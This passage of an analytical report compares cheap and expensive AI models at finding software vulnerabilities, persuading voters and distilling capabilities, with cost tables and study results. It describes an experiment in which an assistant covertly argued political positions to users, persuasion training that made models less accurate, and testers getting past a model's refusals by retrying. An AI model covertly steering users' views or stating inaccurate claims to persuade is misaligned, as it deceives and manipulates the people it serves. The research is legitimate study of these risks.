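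Semgrep's main conclusion, that none of the models found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints", is fair for whole files but too strong for the FreeBSD function, where the best models tested needed only the function itself. The experiment also does not show that expensive models search better than cheap ones. On the OpenBSD file, Opus 4.6 missed the right function in all eight runs, while Qwen mentioned it in all eight, though usually as a secondary finding. Semgrep did not test Mythos, so the results cannot show how much better it would have done.

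AISLE followed up its own first test with a search of entire operating-system kernels, the central programs that control a computer's hardware and memory. The scanner that Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes is a simple open-source program and not the product that AISLE sells. It works in three steps:

1. A cheap model summarises a file, including where outside data enters it.
2. A second request uses the summary to look for common kinds of mistake.
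3. The model reviews each suspected flaw several times and can search the rest of the code for evidence against it.

Anthropic's system starts with the files most likely to contain flaws, but AISLE's scanner reads every file. It scanned about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of the FreeBSD kernel in ten hours, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. This scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the tests on known flaws cost less than $100 in total. That figure is plausible, because reading the whole FreeBSD kernel once at $0.20 per million tokens costs about $15 if a line of code averages ten tokens.

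Fort also tested the scanner on the complete file that contained the showcased FreeBSD flaw. Six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly reported no such flaw in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired file. These results answer much of the objection about isolated code but less of the one about false alarms, because Fort counted only mistaken reports of this flaw and not the scanner's other mistakes in the same file.

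The simple scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Fort argues that the system around a model matters more than the model, and the gap between his free scanner and AISLE's earlier results is some evidence for this. The gap also means that security expertise is itself a scarce input. Small organisations may lack it even when the model costs almost nothing, although experts can put some of what they know into software that anyone can download.

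Running a cheap model many times can make up for some of its weakness. Semgrep notes that a model that needs ten attempts is still good value if each costs a tenth as much. If a model has a one-in-three chance of detecting a flaw on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 98 per cent chance of detecting the flaw at least once in ten attempts. But ten attempts also produce up to ten times as many false alarms, and they do not help with flaws the model has no chance of detecting.

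### Separating real flaws from false alarms

AISLE's scan of FreeBSD still had hundreds of suspected flaws after the model reviewed its own findings. Fort ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Several were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer had confirmed at least one by the time Fort published. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the researcher clearbluejar later ran the same scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. The models seemed to miss the showcased flaw at first and found it on a second run, but it was hard to pick out among the many false positives.

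A specialist has to check these reports, and their time costs far more than the tokens. Suppose checking a report takes two hours at $100 an hour. The table compares a cheap scan, in which one report in 20 is correct, with an expensive one, in which about four in five are correct.

| | Cheap scan | Expensive scan |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the model | $100 | $20,000 |
| Reports to check | 500 | 31 |
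| Real flaws among them | 25 | 25 |
| Cost of checking | $100,000 | $6,200 |
| Total cost per real flaw | $4,004 | $1,048 |

In this example, the scan that costs 200 times as much to run costs about a quarter as much overall. Small organisations may benefit most from the more expensive scan because they have the fewest people to check reports. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, and Fort blames a large number of bad reports for the end of the reward programme at curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. Fort checked only the highest-ranked reports, which saves most of the labour but misses any real flaws further down the list.

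A search can raise few false alarms and still miss most flaws. In a Semgrep benchmark of flaws that let one user reach another user's data, 80 per cent of Mythos's reports were correct, but it found only 20 of 144 confirmed flaws, according to a summary of Evans, Paxton-Fear and colleagues' *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model beat Claude Opus 4.8 when both received only a prompt. Semgrep and AISLE both benefit from such results because they sell tools that run on top of any model, but both published enough detail about their tests of the Mythos flaws for others to repeat them.

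Epoch AI, which does not sell the models it assessed, separates the discovery of flaws from the development of exploits in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). For exploits, it combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Anthropic's own comparison showed a starker difference, with Mythos Preview producing 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 producing two from the same set of flaws in the Firefox browser.

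The evidence on discovery is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic's credits had paid for much more searching, so Epoch AI could not tell how many of these vulnerabilities an older model would have found with the same budget. Mythos added little where people had already searched thoroughly with other AI tools. In curl, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

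Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly better at developing exploits. In finding vulnerabilities, its advantage was probably mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious. The two strengths are related, because a model that can build a working exploit can use it to check its own findings. This makes it hard to help defenders confirm flaws more easily without also giving attackers a more useful tool.

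### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single run on the Linux kernel in which one system handled every stage, confirming 948 vulnerabilities and writing a patch for each. All the vulnerabilities could let someone with limited access to a computer gain control of it. The run cost $1.2 million at OpenAI's prices for its models, or about $1,270 per vulnerability. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at $1,280 per vulnerability and notes that OpenAI had not released the model.

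An OpenAI system found 1,724 flaws in Linux and built working exploits for 55 per cent of them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). The rest may have been harmless, or too hard for the system to exploit. The cost was about $700 per flaw across all 1,724, but a person might still have needed to check many of them. In an earlier project, OpenAI used software to filter the findings, then had security engineers confirm the strongest by hand.

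The Linux kernel has around 40 million lines, so OpenAI spent about $30,000 per million lines, while AISLE spent less than $14 per million lines on FreeBSD. OpenAI also got far more, since each of its 948 findings came with a demonstration and a patch, while AISLE got a list that was mostly unchecked. The comparison therefore doesn't show that either company used its money better. It does show that a cheap first look and a thorough search produce very different results, even though people describe both as scanning a kernel.

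OpenAI also found that stronger models discovered more vulnerabilities. In August, The Hacker News (2026) reported that an earlier OpenAI model had found over 400 similar flaws in a popular kernel that the company did not name. The increase to 948 may reflect a stronger model, but the earlier search may also have covered different code or had a smaller budget.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, compares GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra more directly. Irregular gave both models goals to achieve on real software and hardware, without planting any flaws. Some challenges required finding a new vulnerability, and others involved a known one.

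| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The stronger model succeeded at least twice as often at the first three levels. These results are compatible with AISLE's. A cheap model may recognise a flaw once a well-designed system has directed it to the right code, while a stronger model can find that code and achieve the whole goal with less help.

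### The cost of a complete search

A cost of $1,270 per vulnerability makes the search sound affordable for almost anyone, but it is an average over a search that cost $1.2 million. The first flaws in a program are usually much cheaper to find than the last ones. If one run notices flaw i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of flaws found in n independent runs is:

Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

The sum rises more and more slowly as n grows, so repeated searching has diminishing returns. For example, a program might have 100 flaws. A single run would have a 30 per cent chance of finding each of the 40 easiest, a 3 per cent chance for each of the next 30, and a 0.03 per cent chance for each of the last 30. Each run would cost $20, roughly the average Anthropic paid per run when it ran Mythos Preview a thousand times on OpenBSD.

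| Runs | Total cost | Flaws found | Average cost per flaw | Cost of each additional flaw since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 13 | $1.55 | – |
| 10 | $200 | 47 | $4.27 | $5 |
| 100 | $2,000 | 69 | $29 | $80 |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | 78 | $257 | $2,160 |

The average cost per flaw stays low even when the last flaws cost thousands of dollars each. A searcher who spends $200 finds 47 flaws, while a rival who spends $20,000 finds 78. The rival knows about 31 flaws that the smaller searcher missed. The smaller searcher found almost nothing that the rival missed, since both find the easy flaws.

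The effect of those 31 flaws depends on who finds them. If the maintainer of the software has $20,000 and fixes everything it finds, an attacker with $200 has almost nothing left to exploit. If the budgets are reversed, the attacker still has 31 flaws to exploit. It may need only one, but the others are useful because the maintainer may find and fix some. Since the reward depends on how much each side finds relative to the other, a larger budget can decide the outcome even though each extra dollar finds fewer flaws than the last.

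If both sides can afford 1,000 runs, neither has much of an advantage in the flaws they both find. In this example, the attacker still has about six flaws that the maintainer missed by chance. Maintainers therefore must outspend attackers to leave no openings. But they have some advantages, since they know the code, can see private parts of it, and can prevent whole groups of mistakes by redesigning it.

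Stronger models are more likely to find the hardest flaws. If a new model has a 3 per cent chance of finding each of the last 30 flaws in each run, compared with 0.03 per cent for the older model, 100 runs find 97 flaws in total. An actor limited to the older model would need about 8,000 runs to match that, at a cost of $160,000 instead of $2,000. A developer that keeps its best model private can therefore have an advantage that others cannot match by spending the same amount.

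The $1.2 million covers the use of OpenAI's model but not the research behind it or the engineers who designed the search. Linux gets a new version every nine or ten weeks, so repeating the full search for each version would cost $6 million to $7 million a year, though checking only the changed code would cost less. A bank or a hospital also depends on hundreds of other programs. At OpenAI's price, the $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing would pay for about 83 searches of this size. That sum is more than most companies could spend but small compared with what the largest technology firms spend on data centres.

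Small actors can still benefit from the search if someone else pays for it and shares the results. OpenAI's patches protect a school that runs Linux just as well as they protect OpenAI. No school could have justified spending $1.2 million on the kernel, so here a large company's economies of scale can help everybody. The benefit depends on the company reporting what it finds. A state that ran the same search could keep the vulnerabilities secret and use them for spying or war.

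### Writing and installing fixes

Faster discovery has put pressure on software maintainers. According to TechSpot, researchers recorded about 500 vulnerabilities per Linux release between versions 6.9 and 6.19. The number rose to about 1,000 from version 7.0 and passed 1,500 in version 7.2. AI tools found most of the recent vulnerabilities. Many of these flaws had been there for years, so the larger counts do not mean that Linux has become more dangerous.

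AI is also taking over some of the repair work. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that Torvalds, the creator of Linux, credited AI-written fixes with most of the progress in the latest kernel. In one part of the kernel, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports. Volunteers have less work to do when a bug report comes with a working patch, but they still have to check that the patch doesn't introduce a new mistake.

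A fix protects only those who install it. Large cloud companies can update thousands of machines within days, but a small hospital may rely on equipment that nobody has updated for years, or whose manufacturer has gone out of business. More compute does not remove this delay. Small organisations can therefore remain vulnerable even after a large company has found the flaw, written the fix and released it for free.

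### How far open-weight models trail

Restricted access gives defenders time only until models with similar abilities are available without restrictions. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK government's AI Security Institute, July 2026) estimates that the best open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

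On 70 short tasks set by AISI, including finding flaws and analysing programs, the open-weight GLM-5.2 from June 2026 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On AISI's longer simulated attacks against computer networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

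The open-weight models arrived later but were cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less than the $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An actor that can wait a few months can therefore make many more attempts on the same budget.

The gap in ability that a lag of a few months represents depends on the pace of progress. Like METR, AISI estimates time horizons, but for cybersecurity tasks and at 80 per cent success. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February estimate that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the leading closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The earlier lag of 6 to 10 months would have meant tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times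 as long, so the gap in ability has also narrowed if the pace has stayed the same.

AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months may not hold for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because both improved faster than the trend. AISI warns that the estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match them. If the lag held for Mythos Preview, an equally capable open-weight model would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it still trailed the leading American models in cybersecurity.

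Open-weight models also have fewer safeguards. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot monitor everyone who uses the model, ban those who misuse it or withdraw the copies. Developers can still train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but AISI notes that users with the weights can often undo this training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of the short tasks, and AISI's testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

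## Political persuasion

Small, cheap models can probably persuade voters nearly as well as the best models can. Arguing with a voter is easier than searching millions of lines of code, because the model only has to write a few hundred words on a subject that its training data covers thoroughly, and the argument only has to be good enough to change the voter's mind.

Researchers usually measure political persuasion by asking people how far they agree with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They compare the answers of people who have read a model's message or talked to the model with those of a control group. An effect of six points means that average agreement is six points closer to the position the model argued for than it is in the control group.

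### Model size and single messages

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write 720 messages of 150 to 250 words on ten American political issues. The experiment included 25,982 Americans. The models varied in size by several orders of magnitude. The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers assumed to have at least 300 billion parameters.

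The preprint *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) reports an average persuasive effect of 5.8 points. The effect rose by 1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of model size, or about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

Even this slope probably exaggerates the value of size among competent models. It predicts that a model with 300 billion parameters should beat one with 7 billion by 4.7 points, but Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than the open-weight Qwen1.5-7B. The smallest models steepened the slope because they often wrote incoherent or off-topic text. Once the researchers adjusted for these failures, the relationship between size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. The best models already stayed on topic every time, so they could not improve further there.

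### Conversations

A stronger model might have a larger advantage in a conversation than in a single message, because people can argue back. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6 to 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 3 to 4 points more. About 40 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

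Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model's size, its instructions, the information it had about the user, and its post-training (any training after the initial pre-training). Their most successful form of persuasive training used a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn the main model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. The researchers compare the gains as follows.

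| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Reward model added to open-weight models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Best prompt instead of a basic one | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 |

A better prompt costs nothing, and it increased persuasion more than a tenfold increase in compute is predicted to. The developer's own post-training mattered even more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although both were thought to be the same size. The March version also beat Grok 3, which xAI had trained with an estimated 12 times as much compute. Small actors can benefit from this only if they can do the same kind of post-training, and OpenAI does not publish how it achieved the improvement.

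The small gain from personal information matters because large platforms hold so much of it. Other evidence of this gain is mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81 per cent higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. But that comparison does not separate the effect of the information from any difference between GPT-4 and a human.

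### A small model with a large judge

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. This matched or exceeded the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-4o's training took about 50 times as much compute. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that anyone could take a very small, widely available model and fine-tune it to be as persuasive as a huge proprietary one.

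That claim goes a little further than the experiment. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations with people whose change of opinion they had measured, so a large proprietary model chose every reply the small model gave. When the researchers instead trained the small and large Llama models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations, persuasiveness rose by an insignificant 0.3 points. An open-weight reward model might have done as well as GPT-4o, but the researchers did not test one.

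Persuasive training and prompting also made the models less accurate. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The prompt that told models to use facts and evidence lowered it more, from 78 to 62 per cent for the newer GPT-4o. Lying does not seem to have made the models persuasive, because telling a large Llama model to invent information produced more false claims without making it more convincing. The most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate.

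### Debate champions and canvassers

None of this evidence shows how AI compares with professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; first published in June, revised in November) compared leading commercial models with several groups of people, including debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and were paid more if they did well.

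| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more money than canvassers from a firm that had collected for Save the Children for seven years. It persuaded people to give an extra 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers.

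The AI's advantage came from writing more and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

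This suggests that small models have much of what lets a large model beat a debate champion, because they can also write 300 words in a few seconds. They make more mistakes, but these matter little if the audience can't spot them. However, the study didn't include small models, and one might run out of relevant things to say or fail to answer a good objection.

Stronger models may also have advantages unrelated to how many facts they state. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven commercial models. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people who took its side by 18.7 percentage points, against 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. Urging people to take a specific action was associated with greater persuasion, but citing sources and numbers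 was not. The prompt mattered about as much as the developer. GPT-5's effect was 20.4 percentage points when it was told simply to persuade and 11.0 when it was told to rely on information.

All seven models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. A year earlier, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) had found older Claude models only as persuasive as the advertisements. Better models may explain the improvement, but the newer chatbots also wrote more than twice as much per conversation.

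The persuasive effects of conversations with both AI and humans fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after such conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the human effect was no longer detectable, and the AI's lead was down to 1.5 points. A campaign that wants to keep its advantage therefore has to reach people again, preferably just before they vote.

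### The price of an audience

Participants in these experiments were paid to pay attention. A campaign has to find people who will talk to its chatbot, and this turns out to cost far more than the chatbot does. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to discuss politics with an AI, and got 55 conversations. That is $3.63 each, and running the model added 5 cents. They assumed that a conversation would have the same lasting effect as in their survey, where support for the policy was still about five percentage points higher after a month. The cost per person persuaded is then:

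(cost of reaching someone + cost of running the model) / lasting effect = ($3.63 + $0.05) / 0.05 = $74

Offering people $1 to take part reduced the chatbot's cost to $53. Recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, reduced it to $48. Chen and colleagues put the figure for ordinary YouTube advertisements at $100.

But the comparison depends on counting only 1 per cent of the advertisement's effect in the survey, on the grounds that people pay less attention in real life, while counting all of the chatbot's. The 1 per cent was the lowest estimate from 12 experts. The median was 14 per cent, which would lower the cost of persuading someone by advertisement to about $7. Applying the same discount to chatbots would raise their cost to between $340 and $530. People who choose to start a conversation may pay more attention than people waiting for a video, so the right discount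 for chatbots is probably smaller, but nobody has measured it.

Under any of these assumptions, the model accounts for just over 1 per cent of the cost of a conversation recruited through advertisements, so a free model would save a campaign almost nothing. A campaign might prefer a more expensive model that persuades more people per conversation. Suppose a model trained with ten times the compute is 15 per cent more persuasive, in line with the estimate in the table of gains. A campaign that pays $3.63 to reach each person could then spend up to 60 cents per conversation on the better model, 12 times the price of the ordinary one, without raising its cost per person persuaded. High distribution costs therefore give large campaigns a reason to pay for slightly more persuasive models, even though small actors can get most of the persuasive skill for very little money.

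The number of people who can be reached also limits what more spending can achieve. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States.

Collecting 56,283 conversations to build a persuasive judge like the one that helped Llama would cost about $135,000 at the same Prolific prices ($2.39 per conversation). A national campaign could afford this, but most local activists could not, and they are unlikely to get the data for free. The UK's AI Security Institute bars researchers from sharing most of the debater contest's transcripts, partly because others could use the ones that record changes of opinion to train persuasive models. The owner of a popular assistant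 has many more conversations, but ordinary chat logs don't record what users believed before and after, so collecting that data would also take deliberate effort.

### Covert persuasion by an assistant

A company with a popular assistant already has an audience, without having to pay for one. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed at once, but a company could try to influence them more subtly.

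Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well an AI assistant could covertly change users' opinions. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other common features, and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the assistant began to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally and at most once per conversation. Another group used an unmodified assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

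Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would have shifted about 1 per cent of votes and the open conversation about 21 per cent. The margin of error for the covert effect on votes runs from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 3.7.

The assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the users had heard anything about it from the assistant, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to its home page. Even then, 40 per cent never heard an argument. This explains only part of the difference in effect between the covert and open conversations, since the estimated effect on people who did hear an argument was still only a fifth as large as that of the open conversation.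 A typical covert conversation contained 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose assistant argued more forcefully would probably lose more users, and outside auditors could detect the change by asking the assistant the same questions over time. Rivals could exploit suspicion of bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT correct people's misconceptions about economic policy. A short warning that it was biased against their party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 per cent.

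In recent pilot tests for the covert experiment, single conversations about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, a proprietary one. Anyone with suitable hardware could therefore get about two-thirds of the proprietary model's effect, although DeepSeek V3.2 is much too large for a laptop. The choice of model made far less difference than whether a persuasive conversation took place.

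### Who gains from cheap persuasion

On one reading of this evidence, persuasive skill will spread widely and help those who could never afford professional persuaders. A small charity can use a model that outperforms canvassers who earned £140 an hour in the experiment. The charity may also have supporters who already read its messages, so it does not need to pay for every conversation. Small developers also eventually catch up on measures that have a ceiling, such as persuasiveness on a scale from 0 to 100.

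The other reading is that once everybody has the skill, the advantage moves to whoever controls distribution. Ben Tappin's essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones. For example, a campaign that persuades 12 per cent of the 100,000 people it reaches would win over 12,000, while a rival with a worse model that persuades 8 per cent of a million would win over 80,000. Campaigns also compete for the same votes, so two with equally good models and equal audiences would largely cancel each other out.

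Control of distribution can lie with a social network, which can decide whether to allow other people's chatbots at all, or with the supplier of a model, which can decide which positions the model will argue for. The supplier would have this influence even if every campaign had equal access to the model. So far, experiments show little sign of suppliers using this power. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the models almost always argued for whatever position the researchers assigned. If a supplier refused, a campaign could switch to an open-weight model and lose some persuasiveness but no audience, whereas it has no such substitute for a platform that will not carry its messages.

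The second reading fits the evidence better, but the covert experiment suggests that owning an assistant is worth less than the size of its audience implies. An assistant with 50 million voters among its users would move 500,000 votes if it could shift 1 per cent of them. A campaign would need about 2.4 million open conversations to do the same, more than twice as many as the advertisement could be expected to produce from half of all American adults. But the true covert effect could be zero, and the company would risk its reputation with all 50 million. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Brendan Nyhan and three other political scientists expect AI mostly to reinforce existing patterns of exposure, because most people will keep consuming little political news.

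An assistant's owner may be best placed to persuade users who bring up politics themselves, because it would not need to introduce the subject into unrelated conversations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million American conversations a week would have about five million on those subjects in the ten weeks before a vote, without its owner paying to recruit anyone. But people who ask a chatbot about an election are probably more interested in politics than most, and such people are usually the hardest to persuade.

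## Training cheap models on the answers of costly ones

In the persuasion experiments, a large model chose the best of several replies that a small model had written. Developers more often use distillation, in which they train a small model (the student) to answer as a large one (the teacher) does. The student's developer gets some of the teacher's capabilities without paying for the teacher's expensive training run, so distillation can spread an advantage that one company gained from its compute or secret methods.

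Distillation also helps the companies that are ahead. They routinely use their best models as teachers to make smaller, cheaper versions for their customers.

### What the student copies

In ordinary training, a language model's loss depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In distillation, the teacher's probabilities take the place of that single token:

L = −Σ p_T(a) × ln p_S(a)

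The sum runs over every possible token a, and p_T and p_S are the probabilities the teacher and student assign to it. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Suppose a text reads "She poured herself a cup of tea", and only three words are possible in the last position. Each training step changes the student's score for a word in proportion to the word's target probability minus the probability the student gives it.

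| Next word | Teacher | Student | Change when training on the text | Change when training on the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 60% | 40% | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| tea | 30% | 20% | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| milk | 10% | 40% | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Training on the text gives a loss of −ln 0.2, or 1.61, and lowers the student's probability for coffee, even though coffee is the most common continuation. Training on many other texts would eventually correct this. With the teacher's probabilities, the loss is 1.12 (the minimum is 0.90), and a single step moves the probabilities of all three words in the right direction.

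A developer can do this only if it has the teacher's weights or the owner supplies the probabilities. Most customers of commercial models get only finished replies and train students on these as if people had written them. Over enough replies the average effect is the same, but each reply provides much less information. In the example, a developer would need about 8,000 replies to estimate tea's 30 per cent probability to within one percentage point.

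With the teacher's weights, a developer can also let the student write its own answer and use the teacher's probabilities to correct it token by token, so the student learns to recover from its own mistakes. Alibaba trained its small Qwen3-8B model partly this way, with a much larger Qwen3 model as the teacher. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that the small model was trained without any of the reinforcement learning used on its teacher.

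### DeepSeek-R1's students

In the best-known case, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, in January 2025, together with six models trained on its answers. R1 had learned to work through problems at length, mainly by reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company then used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were worked solutions to reasoning problems, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions. DeepSeek made the six models by fine-tuning open-weight Qwen and Llama models on these examples for two or three passes, without any reinforcement learning.

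The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
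| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

For comparison, GPT-4o scored 9.3 per cent on the competition problems, far below a student small enough to run on a laptop.

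To test whether a small model could have learned this by itself, DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It scored 47.0 per cent on the competition problems, while a model of the same size trained on R1's answers scored 72.6. A larger model's answers can include solutions that a small model would almost never find through reinforcement learning. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, improved on DeepSeek's recipe but still reached only 50 per cent with the same Qwen model. The comparison leaves out the cost of first training R1.

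The smallest student came fairly close to R1 on the easier mathematics but did little better than guessing on the four-option science questions. Its base model already specialised in mathematics, which explains part of this difference. A small model also has less room to store facts, and training on worked solutions does not increase that room.

### When distillation saves compute

In a larger and more controlled study, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. Most of the researchers worked at Apple. They found that the student's loss L_S depends on the teacher only through the teacher's own loss L_T, however large the teacher is and however long it trained. In simplified form, their law is:

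L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the student's size, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. The second term measures how badly the student imitates the teacher. It shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, but the factor g grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Beyond a certain point, improving the teacher makes the student worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. A developer with a very small model may therefore do better with a mediocre teacher than with the best one.

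Distillation used compute more efficiently than ordinary training only under two conditions. First, the student's training had to be fairly short, because ordinary training catches up given enough compute or text, though this takes longer for larger students. Second, the teacher had to exist already or have other uses. A developer that has no teacher and wants only one small model would do better to train it directly.

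A hypothetical case shows why the second condition matters. A student with 1 billion parameters trains on 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 10 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running a model takes about two.

| Stage | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10^20 |
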